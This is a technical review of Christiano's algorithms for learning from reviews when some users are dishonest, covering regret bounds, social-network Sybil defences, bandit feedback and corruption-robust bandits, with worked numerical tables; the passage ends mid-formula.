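Suppose there are 10,000 users, 90% of them honest, with 1,000 experts and 20 decisions per user. The figures below leave out constants, so they are better for comparing methods than for predicting actual losses.

When the most anyone can lose is 20, a user who learns alone has a regret bound of √(20 × 6.9), or about 11.8. If the 9,000 honest users knew each other and pooled their data, the bound would be about 0.12 each. With Christiano's full algorithm it is about 2.7, which is much better than learning alone but still more than 20 times the bound with a known honest set.

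Nearly all of the 2.7 comes from finding out which users to believe, since N·h(0.1) is about 3,251 in the formula and log M is only 6.9. Once the service pools everyone's data, the bound depends heavily on the share of dishonest users and little on the number of experts. With a million experts instead of a thousand, it would hardly change, whereas the bound for a lone user would rise to 16.6.

| Dishonest share of users | Regret bound per honest user |
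|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
| 0.1% | 0.41 |
| 1% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 5.3 |
| 90% | 8.1 |
| 99% | 10.6 |

Christiano calls the guarantees strong even when the overwhelming majority of users are adversarial. When 99% are, the bound is still below the 11.8 for learning alone, but only slightly, so honest users gain little from pooling. At the other end of the table, ten dishonest accounts among 10,000 more than triple the bound.

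### Users with different tastes

Suppose that the honest users fall into m taste groups, each with its own best expert. The same algorithm then competes with a benchmark in which every group follows its own best expert, with total regret of at most

O(√(T(m log M + N log m))),

plus the slowly growing term. The proof applies the bound for a single H to each group and adds up the results. The first part of the formula is the cost of finding m good experts. The second is the cost of finding out which of the m groups each user belongs to.

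If all 10,000 users in the example are honest but have five different tastes, the bound is about 5.7 per user. With ten tastes it is 6.8.

Christiano argues that this can't be improved much. Suppose the service had a list of ten equally large taste groups and the best expert for each, but a new user didn't know which group to join. That user would still have to learn which of ten experts to follow, with a regret of about √(20 × log 10), or 6.8.

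### Many reports or many accounts

Christiano's claim that the number of dishonest users matters, and not the volume of their false data, is true of only some versions of the algorithm.

The dissertation analyses several versions of the "filter", the part of the algorithm that decides when an expert should advise. All of their regret bounds contain an error term that grows with the number of rounds. Under what Christiano calls strong competition, a round adds to this term only in proportion to the probability that the expert advised, so once an expert has stopped advising a spammer, further spam adds almost nothing. Under weak competition, every round adds its full amount regardless of that probability.

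His Theorem 13 uses a strong filter, which starts with a fixed probability that each user is honest. If that probability is right, then for a learning rate η and Tₕ rounds serving honest users,

honest-user regret ≤ ηTₕ + O((log M + N·h(β))/η).

Theorem 14 uses a weak filter, which starts by trusting everyone completely. Honest users then add nothing to the cost of learning whom to trust, and the bound is

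honest-user regret ≤ ηT + O((log M + βN)/η).

This replaces N·h(β) with the number of dishonest users, βN, which is smaller when most users are honest. In exchange, the first term now counts all T rounds, including those that attackers create.

The next table compares the two, assuming the best choice of η, with the bound for naive pooling from the previous section. It shows regret per honest user for 9,000 honest users and 1,000 experts, again leaving out constants. Each honest user makes 20 decisions in the first three rows and 500 in the last.

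| Attack | Strong filter | Weak filter | Naive pooling | Learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 accounts, 20 reports each | 2.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 11.8 |
| 1,000 accounts, 2,000 reports each | 2.7 | 5.2 | 20 (the maximum) | 11.8 |
| 10,000 accounts, 1 report each | 5.4 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 11.8 |
| 1,000 accounts, 500 reports each | 13.5 | 7.9 | 56 | 58.8 |

The claim holds for the strong filter. When the attackers send 100 times as many reports, its bound stays at 2.7, while the weak filter's bound more than triples and naive pooling loses its guarantee. With 20,000 reports per account, the weak filter's bound would be 15.8, worse than learning alone. The full algorithm of the 2016 paper has the same weakness, because its most detailed bound includes a term for rounds that serve dishonest users. The version of the method that uses a social network also has this weakness.

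An attacker can do more damage against every filter by opening more accounts. Ten thousand accounts with one report each send half as much false data as the attack in the first row, but they double the strong filter's bound. Naive pooling has the best bound against this attack, since each fake report can add at most 1 to honest users' total loss, however it is used. The robust bounds are better over longer periods, as in the last row, because they grow with the square root of the number of decisions, while the damage to naive pooling grows in proportion to that number. Christiano concedes that the simplest version gives little protection until each user has made at least a handful of decisions. This is a serious limitation because many sites have mostly occasional users.

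The strong filter's advantage also depends on choosing η well. The best value depends on Tₕ, the number of honest rounds, which the service can't observe. If the service sets η from the total number of rounds instead, attackers can push η down by flooding the site with reports, which raises honest users' regret. A reasonable guess at Tₕ prevents this, since a guess that is wrong by a factor of four raises the best bound by only 25%. A shop, for example, may be able to base its guess on roughly how often real customers buy things.

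Newer work suggests that the guess isn't needed in principle. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) describes sleeping-experts algorithms whose regret against each expert grows with the square root of the number of rounds in which that expert was awake. The algorithms don't have to be tuned to that number. Using them in the slow solution, which has a copy of every expert for every set of users, would give a bound that counts only honest rounds, but it would also bring back the impossible number of copies.

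### Guarantees for many groups at once

Protecting an unknown honest set is a special case of a problem Blum and Mansour had already studied. Their "time selection functions" each give every round a weight between 0 and 1, and the learner must have low regret under every function's weights. To protect honest users, each set of users would have its own function, equal to 1 in rounds that serve a user in the set and 0 otherwise. Blum and Mansour treat each pair of an action and a time selection function as a sleeping expert, much as in the slow solution.

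Their most general bound also covers alternatives that modify the learner's own choices, such as buying Microsoft shares whenever the learner bought IBM. With M experts and every subset of N users, the bound is O(√(TM(log M + N))). Khot and Ponnuswami, in *Minimizing Wide Range Regret with Time Selection Functions*, removed the extra factor of M inside the square root, which gives the same bound as Christiano's basic algorithm. Christiano's main improvement was therefore speed. A general method has to handle a separate function for each of the 2ᴺ subsets, while his uses the fact that a subset is a yes-or-no decision about each user.

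Most later research in this area is about fairness to groups that the designer can list, such as patients over 65 or patients at one clinic. Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, let each group propose its own prediction rule, which sleeps whenever someone outside the group arrives. Each group then gets predictions nearly as accurate as its own rule's, even when groups overlap. *Stronger Neyman Regret Guarantees for Adaptive Experimental Design* (2025) similarly uses sleeping experts for experiments that adjust as results come in.

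Blum and Lykouris point out that under such a guarantee, no group gains much by leaving to set up its own service. The same holds under Christiano's bound for any set of users who would all follow one expert. But Blum and Lykouris also show that a group that stays can sometimes do better by hiding one of its prediction rules from a standard sleeping-experts algorithm. Running a separate learner for every intersection of groups removes this incentive, but the number of intersections grows exponentially with the number of groups. Their result is about hidden rules rather than false reports, but it is another sign that a regret guarantee doesn't make people truthful.

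Two papers from October 2026 help to show which terms in the bounds are unavoidable. Sun and colleagues prove that the dependence on the logarithm of the number of groups can't be improved in general. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, proves upper and lower bounds on how much data a learner needs to do well on every group in a very large collection. If the groups are all possible sets of N users, the learner needs about N/ε² observations for an average error of ε, however much computing power it has. Christiano's basic bound reaches an average regret of ε after about the same number of rounds, when N is much larger than log M. This is good evidence that the N in his bound is unavoidable when protecting every possible set, and not a defect of his algorithm.

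Okoroafor also reaches the optimal rate without keeping a weight for every pair of a group and a rule, by calling a subroutine that finds the best-fitting pair for a given set of weighted data. That subroutine can be very hard to build, even when finding the best group and finding the best rule are each easy. Okoroafor has a simpler method for cases where each user belongs to only a few groups, but it doesn't fit here because every user belongs to half of all possible sets of users.

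These 2026 methods are a poor substitute for Christiano's algorithm when some users are attackers. Both papers assume that observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and attackers violate that assumption when they change their reports in response to the service's recommendations. Sun and colleagues also prove that errors can shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, if the best rule for a group is clearly better than the others throughout that group. This result is also limited by the assumption of independent draws, but it might still be useful for honest users whose tastes differ.

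The research on listed groups suggests a way to lower the regret bound for honest users. Protecting every possible set among 10,000 users makes the bound large because there are so many sets. If a service could list 1,000 candidate sets and be confident that one of them was the honest set, the bound in the main example would fall from 2.7 to about 0.18. Few services could write such a list, but many know something about which users are likely to belong together, for instance from a network of friendships.

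## Using a network of relationships between users

Links between users, such as friendships or past trades, are evidence about whose reports to trust if honest people mostly deal with other honest people. The filters in the previous section can't use this evidence because they learn about each user separately. A hundred reports may show that an account is dishonest, but the filters learn nothing from them about the accounts closest to it. Christiano replaces the separate learners with one that learns about all users together.

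### The crossing share

Picture the users as points, with a link between any two who have a relationship. To keep the formulas simple, Christiano assumes that every user has the same number of links, d, although the algorithm doesn't need this. The bound depends on the crossing share, α_E(H), which is the share of links that run between the honest set H and everyone else. (E stands for the set of links.)

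The dissertation defines this share, α_E(H), in two slightly different ways. In Chapter 1, it is the chance that a random link of a random honest user leads out of H. In Chapter 4, it is the chance that a random link of a random user, honest or not, leads from a member of H to a non-member. The theorems use the Chapter 4 definition.

Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 users are honest, everyone has 100 links, and each honest user has one link to a dishonest account. The Chapter 1 share is then 1% and the Chapter 4 share is 0.9%. The difference is larger for small groups. If H is a group of 500 vegetarians and half of their links are to people outside the group, the Chapter 1 share is 50% and the Chapter 4 share is 2.5%. In the theorems, the group's total loss is the Chapter 4 share multiplied by the number of users, N. Dividing this loss among the group's members gives the Chapter 1 share, so the vegetarians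 gain little from the network even if they are all honest.

Christiano expects the crossing share to be far smaller than the dishonest share of users, just as malicious people are rarer among someone's Facebook friends than on the internet as a whole.

### Labelling all the users together

Each expert now has to label every user as someone to advise or someone to ignore. This is a case of online local learning, which *Online Local Learning via Semidefinite Programming* (Christiano, 2014) set out in general form. In each round, the learner receives two items, guesses a label for each, and suffers a loss that depends on the pair of labels. It tries to do nearly as well as the best fixed labelling of all the items. For example, the items could be sports teams and the labels their skill levels, with a loss whenever the team labelled as weaker wins.

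There are as many labellings as sets of users, so the learner again can't keep a weight for each labelling. Finding the best labelling is NP-hard in general, even if the learner knows all the losses, so no fast method is known and probably none exists. But the learner only has to make predictions, and it can do that without finding a labelling, an approach Christiano calls "cutting out the middle man".

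To make predictions, the learner needs only the probabilities, for each pair of users, that both are honest, that both are dishonest, or that one is honest and the other isn't. For 10,000 users, these probabilities fit in a table with 20,000 rows and 20,000 columns, or 400 million entries.

However, a table can be plausible for every pair of users and still be impossible as a whole. Suppose a table says that any two of Ann, Bob and Cat always have different labels. With only two labels, at least two of the three must match. If the learner could use tables like this, every pair of users would be a separate problem, and regret would be at least of order √(TN²). The bound would then be meaningful only after each user had made roughly as many decisions as there are users.

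Christiano rules out most impossible tables by requiring the table to be positive semidefinite. If an honest label scores +1 and a dishonest one −1, the square of Ann, Bob and Cat's total score can't be negative, so neither can its average. But in the impossible table, that average would be −3, because each of the three people contributes 1 and each of the three pairs contributes −2. In a positive semidefinite table, the average square is never negative for any weighted sum of the labels, and a computer can check this efficiently.

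Some impossible tables still satisfy the condition. For instance, it allows every pair among the three to differ 75% of the time, although the true maximum is two thirds. Christiano therefore calls the tables pseudodistributions. The extra tables don't weaken the guarantee, because the set also includes every real labelling. A learner that does nearly as well as the best table therefore does nearly as well as the best labelling.

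### Choosing a table in each round

The learner chooses its table by mirror descent, a general method that includes multiplicative weights as a special case. In each round, it picks the table X that minimises

η × (total past loss of X) + R(X).

R is called the regulariser, and it acts as a penalty on committing too early. Without it, the learner would always switch to whichever table had done best so far, and an adversary could exploit this just as in the two-expert example at the start. Up to constants, the regret is at most

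ηT + (R(X*) − min R)/η,

where X* is the table for the correct labelling. A good regulariser must curve sharply enough that one report can't move the learner far, while its values stay within a narrow range.

For multiplicative weights, the regulariser is negative entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so the learner starts out undecided. A pseudodistribution may not correspond to any real distribution over labellings, in which case it has no entropy in the usual sense. But for every positive semidefinite table, there is a set of bell-curve (Gaussian) variables with matching averages of products. Among all distributions with those averages, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, which depends only on the logarithm of the table's determinant. For two labels, Christiano therefore uses

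R(X) = −log det(2X + I),

where I is the identity matrix, which keeps the determinant from reaching zero.

In a simplified version with two users whose labels have correlation c, the determinant is 4 − c². It is largest when c is 0 and smallest when the labels always match or always differ. The regulariser therefore favours treating users as unrelated until there is evidence that they are related.

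The log-determinant regulariser has a range of at most 2N log 2, while the true entropy over all labellings has a range of N log 2. Using the regulariser in place of the entropy therefore increases the regret bound by only a constant factor, and the bound is still of order √(TN). An earlier method by Hazan, Kale and Shalev-Shwartz used another kind of entropy, and its bound was larger by a factor of √(log N), or about 3 for 10,000 users.

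So far the learner has ignored the links. To use them, Christiano subtracts from R a reward for giving linked users the same label. The reward is 2/d times the total probability that linked users match, with each link counted once in each direction. The correct labelling earns this reward on every link except those that cross between honest and dishonest users, so its value of R is now close to the minimum. In the regret bound, the cost of learning whom to trust falls from order N to

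N(α_E + (log d)/d).

The hard part of the proof is showing that no table does much better than the correct one by having both a large determinant and a large reward. The two conflict, because the determinant is largest when users are unrelated and the reward is largest when linked users match. The (log d)/d term allows for tables that partly achieve both, which is easier when each user has few links.

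In an extreme case, the network consists of separate groups of 101 users, and each user is linked to everyone else in their group. Before any reports arrive, R is lowest when all members of each group share a label. The learner therefore starts by treating each group as one person, and has to learn about 99 groups instead of 10,000 users. Similarly, if fake accounts link only to each other, evidence against one counts against all of them.

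### What the network is worth

Christiano's Theorem 15 puts this filter into the algorithm from the previous section. With the best learning rate,

honest-user regret ≤ O(√(T(N(α_E + (log d)/d) + log M))).

The bound for the weak filter, which starts by trusting everyone, had βN in place of N(α_E + (log d)/d). The next table gives the new bound per user for a first decision, where each user can lose at most 1, ignoring constants and the tiny log M term.

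| Share of links that cross | 10 links each | 100 links each | 1,000 links each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 5% | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Sparse networks help little, even when no links connect honest and dishonest users. Christiano writes in his introduction that the per-user bound depends on √(kα_E) and is "already meaningful" for a user's first decision. If 1% of links connect honest and dishonest users, √(kα_E) is 0.10 for that decision. The full theorem adds a (log d)/d term, which raises the bound to 0.24 when each user has 100 links.

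The proof also multiplies (log d)/d by 16, which alone raises the 0.24 to about 0.87, and other constants would push it past 1. So for networks of ordinary density, the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about a first decision. The proof wasn't designed to give small constants, though, and the algorithm may do much better in practice.

The network is more useful over longer periods. In the main example from the previous section, with 1,000 dishonest accounts among 10,000 and 20 decisions each, the weak filter's bound was 1.6 per honest user. If 1% of links cross, the bound falls to 1.2 with 100 links per user and 0.66 with 1,000. But when dishonest users are rare, the network can make the bound worse. With 100 links per user and 1% crossing, it helps only if more than 5.6% of users are dishonest. Since the proof handles each expert separately, a service could make two copies of every expert,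 one with each filter, and get close to the better of the two bounds.

Christiano shows that sparse links unavoidably cause a loss of at least order N/d. Suppose the network consists of N/d separate clusters, and only one user in each ever makes a decision. The links then provide no useful information, and the learner still has to learn about N/d unrelated users. He knows of no statistical reason why the loss should be higher than this. Removing the log d would lower the bound for 100 links with 1% crossing from 0.24 to 0.14.

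Fake accounts can still do damage if there are enough of them. Suppose 10,000 honest users have 100 links each, one of them to a fake account, and everyone makes one decision. With 10,000 fake accounts, the network bound per honest user is about 0.45, while the weak filter's bound is 1.4, which guarantees nothing. With 90,000 fake accounts, the network bound rises to 2.2, even though honest users have no more links to fake accounts than before. This is because each new account adds (log d)/d to the loss from learning and also adds a round.

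### Computing time and hidden cliques

The learner finds each expert's table by solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over positive semidefinite matrices. With 1,000 experts, it must solve 1,000 of these programs per recommendation. Christiano, discussing a related algorithm that solves one program per round, says the time for each program grows faster than the square of the number of users. Going from 10,000 users to a million would therefore make each program more than 10,000 times slower to solve. He suggests that a method based on random walks might solve them in nearly linear time, but leaves this as an open problem. The algorithm proves that efficient learning is possible in principle, but no large site could run it in its current form.

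Christiano also notes that the planted clique problem is a barrier to better regret bounds. Suppose coin tosses decide which pairs among n = 1,000,000 people are friends, and then someone secretly picks a group and makes all its members friends with each other. *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* explains that the group can be found in principle if it has more than about 2 log₂ n members, which here is about 40. But the known fast algorithms need a group of order √n, or about 1,000. As of September 2026, nobody had found a polynomial-time algorithm for groups much smaller than that, according to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026).

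*Label optimal regret bounds for online local learning* (Awasthi, Charikar and colleagues, 2015) makes the connection to learning. It splits the people into clusters and treats each cluster as an item, with its members as the possible labels. In each round, the learner picks one person from each of two clusters and scores a point if the two are friends. If there is a hidden clique, always picking its members scores far more points than any method could expect in a purely random network, where no method scores in much more than half the rounds. The score of a learner with low enough regret would therefore show whether the clique exists.

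This barrier concerns how regret depends on the number of possible labels, L. Awasthi and colleagues proved that Christiano's algorithm has regret of order √(NLT), and that an efficient algorithm with a substantially better dependence on L would solve the planted clique problem. With unlimited computing power, regret of order √(NT log L) is possible. For 100 labels, the second bound is lower by a factor of nearly five. For the two labels used here, the factor is only 1.7, so the barrier hardly matters when the question is whether a user is honest. The barrier also doesn't rule out removing the log d, since the argument involves no network of relationships.

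### Do fake accounts lack real friends?

Christiano's assumption that few links connect honest and dishonest users was already common in computer security. *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks*, a 2011 survey by Haifeng Yu, explains the reasoning behind SybilGuard and its successor SybilLimit, which Yu helped design. An attacker can freely create any number of accounts and link them to each other, but each link to an honest user, which Yu calls an attack edge, requires a real person's trust. If there are many fake accounts and few attack edges, the network has a bottleneck between its honest and fake parts.

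SybilLimit uses random walks to find the bottleneck. A walk starts at one account and repeatedly moves to a random friend of the current account, for perhaps 20 or 30 steps. Averaged over honest starting points, the chance that a walk crosses an attack edge is at most gw/n, where g is the number of attack edges, w the number of steps and n the number of honest users. With a million honest users, 1,000 attack edges and 20 steps, this bound is 2%.

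To check a stranger, an honest user compares the last links of many such walks with the last links of the stranger's walks, and accepts the stranger if any link appears in both sets. Two honest users who each have 6,000 random links out of ten million will share at least one about 97% of the time. Capping how many strangers each link can admit limits the damage from walks that strayed into the fake part of the network. On real networks of 100,000 to a million users, SybilLimit accepted about 95% of honest users and 10 to 20 fake accounts per attack edge.

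SybilLimit needs much stricter conditions than Christiano's algorithm. Its guarantee requires the number of attack edges to be well below n/w, which is one for every 20 honest users if walks have 20 steps. In the example where each user has 100 links and 1% of honest users' links cross, there is an average of one attack edge per honest user, or 20 times n/w. Christiano's algorithm can tolerate this many because it also uses the reports, so it doesn't have to identify fake accounts from the network alone.

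SybilLimit also assumes that honest users form a single well-connected network, so that short random walks reach all parts of it. Researchers disagree about whether real networks are this well connected. Yu attributes much of the disagreement to whether researchers first remove accounts with few links, which make up more than half of all accounts in some datasets. Christiano's bound doesn't require honest users to be well connected, because an honest population split into several communities has no more crossing links than a united one.

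Both approaches suffer if real people accept fake friends. *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure* (Schonebeck, Snook and Yu, 2016) cites evidence that this happens on the Chinese social network RenRen. Many fake accounts there were isolated from each other but had many links to honest users, which the paper calls a periphery attack. Such an attack has more attack edges than fake accounts, so a guarantee of at most 10 to 20 fakes per attack edge allows all of them in. In another team's simulation on a real network, defences that look for bottlenecks did poorly against such attacks.

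The RenRen study shows that the assumption can fail badly. But it dates from 2014, before chatbots could keep up a convincing conversation, so it may be a poor guide to how readily people accept fake friends today.

A periphery attack does less damage to Christiano's guarantee. If everyone has d links, the dishonest users have βNd in total, so the crossing share can't exceed β even if all those links go to honest users. With 10% of users dishonest and 100 links each, the first-decision bound is at worst 0.38, compared with 0.32 for the weak filter, so the attack cancels the network's benefit but does little more. This limit depends on users having equal numbers of links, and a fake account with thousands of friends could do more harm. A site could reduce that risk by capping the links it counts per account.

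Schonebeck and colleagues respond to periphery attacks by assuming instead that a random fraction of honest users will accept anyone, while the rest refuse all fake accounts. Real friends also tend to be close to each other in ways such as location, income or political views. A fake account that collects gullible friends from all over the network won't have many links in any one neighbourhood. Their method approves honest users in the well-connected core of the network and, under their assumptions, no fake accounts. It does not classify users at the edges, because the structure of the network can't distinguish them from isolated fakes. A service could learn from the core alone if the core is large enough and its members have similar tastes to everyone else.

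A site also has to decide which relationships to count. Yu argues that Facebook friendships show too little trust, because people accept friends they have never met. SybilLimit requires each pair of friends to exchange a secret key outside the system, which is a lot to ask of users. As a compromise, Yu suggests inferring trust from behaviour, such as regular video calls between two users.

Being this selective could worsen Christiano's bound. The first-decision bound is 0.39 when each user has 20 trusted links and none lead to fake accounts, but 0.24 when each user has 1,000 casual links and 5% of them do. The casual network remains better until about 14% of its links lead to fake accounts, so a site using this algorithm should be slow to discard casual links just because some of them do.

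## When only the chosen option gets feedback

The algorithms described so far need a loss for every expert, but buyers can review only the seller they used. Christiano's dissertation extends the method to bandit feedback in the contextual bandit setting. In each round, the experts recommend options, the service picks one, and the user reports the loss from that option alone. One review can still count for or against several experts, because they may have recommended the same seller.

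### Estimating losses nobody saw

The standard method is to divide the observed loss by the probability of the choice and record a zero for every option the service didn't choose. Suppose the service picks a seller 10% of the time, and buying from that seller results in a loss of 0.6. The estimate is 6 in one round out of ten and 0 in the others, which averages 0.6. This inverse-probability estimate is right on average no matter how rarely the service picks the seller.

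The estimate is also noisy. Its standard deviation in this example is 1.8, three times the loss. If the service picked the seller 1% of the time, the standard deviation would be about ten times the loss.

Christiano uses a version of the estimate that compares each expert with the service. If the service picks option a, the estimated excess loss of expert x is

(qˣ(a)/q(a) − 1) × ℓ(a),

where ℓ(a) is the reported loss, q(a) is the probability with which the service picks a, and qˣ(a) is the probability with which expert x recommends it. Suppose one expert always recommends seller A, whose loss is 0.4, and another always recommends seller B, whose loss is 0.6. The service picks A 90% of the time, so its own expected loss is 0.42.

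| | Estimate if the service picks A (90%) | Estimate if the service picks B (10%) | Average | True excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert for A | 0.04 | −0.60 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Expert for B | −0.40 | 5.40 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

A single report about B moves the estimate for B's expert more than ten times as much as a report about A moves the estimate for A's expert. A liar who happens to be sent to B therefore has extra influence, but liars can't control which option the service draws, so on average they gain nothing from this.

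### Correcting for the noise

The algorithm still combines a filter for each expert with a main learner, but both now use estimated losses. Their regret bounds contain an error term that grows with the square of the losses. This term was harmless when losses were at most 1, but the square of an estimated loss can be very large. The problem is worst for experts that recommend rarely chosen options, and the best expert for honest users may be one of them.

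Christiano's remedy is to penalize noisy experts less. The main learner takes the estimate of each expert's excess loss and subtracts η times the square of that estimate, up to a limit, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, an estimate of 10 is reduced to 9, 50 to 25, and anything from 100 upwards to zero. The filters receive the estimates without this reduction, but capped at 1/η.

The discount in the main learner works because it cancels exactly the amount that the best expert's noise can add to honest users' regret under the filter's guarantee. This leaves a term for the discounts given to all the experts, each weighted by how likely the service is to follow that expert. If the service picks an option with probability q, the squared estimates for an expert recommending it average about 1/q, and the experts recommending it together have a share q of the influence. The product is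 1 however small q is, so the total is at most the number of distinct options that the experts recommend.

This number is S in Christiano's bound. If experts can recommend several options with different probabilities, S is the sum, over all options, of the highest probability that any expert gives to that option. It is 1 when all the experts agree, and it can't exceed the number of options or the number of experts. The bound is

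honest-user regret ≤ O(ηST + (log M + R(H))/η),

where R(H) is the cost of learning who is honest. With the best η, this becomes O(√(ST(log M + R(H)))).

The theorem as printed assumes only a weak filter, but its proof requires a strong one. When an expert has almost stopped advising a user, the service may hardly ever pick that expert's options for that user, so the estimates become extremely noisy. A weak filter's bound includes all of this noise, however rarely the expert advises. The only filter Christiano shows to be strong learns about each user separately, and its R(H) is N·h(β) if it starts from the right share of honest users. He therefore has no proof that a network of relationships helps when users review only what they bought.

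### More decisions than options

R(H) is usually of order N, so with k decisions per user, the bound is about √(Sk) for each honest user. Nobody can lose more than k, so the bound is informative only when √(Sk) is smaller than k. This requires k to be larger than S, meaning that each user has made more decisions than there are options. If only 10% of users are dishonest, R(H) is smaller and the threshold falls to about 0.4 times the number of options, but someone choosing among 100 sellers would still have to make about 40 purchases before the bound became informative.

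The next table shows how many decisions each user must make before the bound falls to 0.1 per decision. As before, the figures assume 10,000 users, 10% of them dishonest, and 1,000 experts. They leave out constants.

| Distinct options (S) | Learning alone | Robust pooling | Pooling with a known honest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,400 | 80 | 1 |
| 10 | 6,900 | 400 | 1 |
| 100 | 69,000 | 4,000 | 8 |

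Robust pooling is much faster than learning alone because a lone user has to search through all 1,000 experts. Most of this advantage disappears when there is one expert for each seller, because a lone user can then use better methods that have regret of about √(kS). Christiano concedes that in this case his bound is essentially as bad as having each user learn independently.

S depends only on what the experts recommend in a given round. A marketplace with thousands of sellers can keep S small by having the experts choose from a shortlist of three. A yes-or-no decision about a single seller has only two options.

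Bandit feedback also removes the strong filter's protection against spam, because T in the bound now includes dishonest users' rounds. With ten options and 20 decisions per user, the bound is about 9 per honest user. If the 1,000 dishonest accounts send 2,000 reports each, the bound rises to about 30, which is more than the 20 a user can lose at most.

### Why a better algorithm can't fix this

In 2016, Christiano expected that, without statistical assumptions, regret under bandit feedback must be at least of order √(TAN), where A is the number of options. The dissertation's bound has this form, and its Theorem 17 shows that no algorithm can give a useful guarantee much earlier than this bound does.

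The construction has N users, S options and one expert for each option. Each user makes S/2 decisions. For each user and option, a fair coin flip sets the loss to 0 or 1 the first time the user gets that option. If the service gives the user the same option again, the loss is 1.

Under these rules, a new option has an average loss of ½, because the service has no information about how the coin landed, and a repeated option has a loss of 1. Each user's expected total loss is therefore at least S/4, or half the maximum, whatever the service does.

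We can now find an option that would have been better. The users have tried at most NS/2 user-option pairs, so at least one option, a*, has been tried by no more than half of the users. Among the users who never tried a*, about half have a coin that gives it a loss of 0 in every round. This group, H, contains roughly a quarter of all users, and its benchmark is 0. The actual losses of users in H are still about S/4 each, because with many options very few users are much luckier than average.

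With 10,000 users, 100 sellers and 50 purchases per user, H has about 2,500 members. They lose about 25 each, although they would have lost nothing by always buying from one particular seller.

The printed proof sets the loss for a repeated option to 0, which would invalidate the argument, because the service could give each user the same option every time and nobody would lose more than 1 in total. The rest of the proof requires a loss of 1 for repeats, and with that value, finding a good option gives the service no lasting advantage.

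Pooling fails in this construction even if everyone reports truthfully, because one user's experience with a seller doesn't help predict another's. The members of H have only a* in common, and none of them has tried it. If the service cannot assume that users have similar experiences, each user has to test the options personally, which takes about as many decisions as there are options.

Regret compares the service with the losses a* had in each round, given what actually happened. If the service had sent a member of H to a* every time, every purchase after the first would have had a loss of 1. The theorem rules out a guarantee against losses that react to the service's choices in this way. This matters less for ordinary shops, because most sellers don't get worse as soon as a customer returns.

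### If honest users have the same experience

Awerbuch and Kleinberg (2005), in *Competitive Collaborative Learning*, avoid the barrier by assuming that honest users fall into coalitions whose members would have the same expected experience if they tried the same product at the same time. Quality can change over time, and dishonest users can do anything, as long as a constant share of all users is honest.

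Under this assumption, every member of the coalition can learn from an honest review, so members can share the work of testing. If 9,000 honest buyers split evenly among 100 sellers, each seller gets 90 honest trials before anyone buys twice. Awerbuch and Kleinberg prove that the average regret per honest user falls to any chosen small constant in a number of rounds that grows only like a power of a logarithm (polylogarithmic time).

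In their method, as Christiano describes it, each user finds either a good option or another person they can delegate the choice to, and that person may delegate in turn. Finding a person to delegate to can be much quicker than finding a good seller, because a fixed share of the users is honest, while perhaps only one seller in a thousand is good.

A dishonest seller has a reason to break the assumption by treating only known reviewers well. Their reviews would then be honest and accurate but would still mislead the next buyer.

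### Limiting the amount of false data

Another line of research leaves users out of the model and limits how much of the data an attacker changes. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) started this work, motivated by fake reviews and click fraud. Each option has a fixed distribution of rewards, and an attacker can alter the rewards in each round before the learner sees the one for the option it chose. The corruption budget, C, is the sum of the largest changes the attacker makes in each round, so a completely false report can use up to 1 of the budget.

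Standard bandit algorithms are fast because they drop bad options after a few observations. Over T rounds, an attacker may need to corrupt only about log T early ones to make the learner permanently drop the best option. Lykouris and colleagues prevent this by running several learners at different speeds. If a slow learner is active in one round out of a thousand, an attacker who corrupts 1,000 rounds alters only about one of its observations. The fast learners make most of the early choices, and the slow ones can override them later.

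*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) introduced a simpler method that never drops an option. It works in periods of increasing length, and in each period it tries an option less often if that option looked bad in the previous period. It ignores older data, so the effect of an attack fades. *Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) improved the bound again.

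The table compares the three regret bounds, omitting constants and logarithms. Δ is the gap between the best option and each of the others. The last column assumes ten options, Δ = 0.1 and a budget of 100.

| Method | Regret bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | SC × (S − 1)/Δ | 90,000 |
| Gupta and colleagues | SC + (S − 1)/Δ | 1,090 |
| *Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* | C + S/Δ | 200 |

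Lykouris and colleagues prove that any algorithm with logarithmic regret on clean data must, in some cases, have regret proportional to the corruption C, so there is little room to improve the dependence on C further. Later researchers have extended the approach to other kinds of feedback, including pairwise comparisons, according to *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025).

A budget counts false reports, no matter how many accounts send them. This suits a service whose attackers can create accounts freely but can't send much data in total. It is a poor fit when a few accounts send a lot. The next table compares regret per honest user under the best of these bounds and under Christiano's, for ten options, 9,000 honest users and 1,000 dishonest accounts, again leaving out constants.

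| Decisions per honest user | Fake reports per dishonest account | Christiano | Corruption budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 9.0 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 20 (the maximum) | 20 (the maximum) |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 90 | 222 |

The budget bound is better over short periods but worse over long ones, because it grows in proportion to the number of fake reports, while Christiano's grows with the square root of the total. But this comparison makes the budget approach look better than it is, because its bound holds only if each seller has the same average quality for every honest buyer.

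### Teams with malicious members

In research on cooperating bandit learners, members of a team face the same set of options and share what they learn, but some members are malicious ("Byzantine") and may send any message. In *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020), members recommend options to each other, and honest members who have found the best option block anyone who recommends a bad one. The guarantee holds even if malicious members collude or give good advice until others trust them.

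If everyone can talk to everyone, methods of this kind have regret per honest member of order

(βN + S/((1 − β)N)) × (log T)/Δ,

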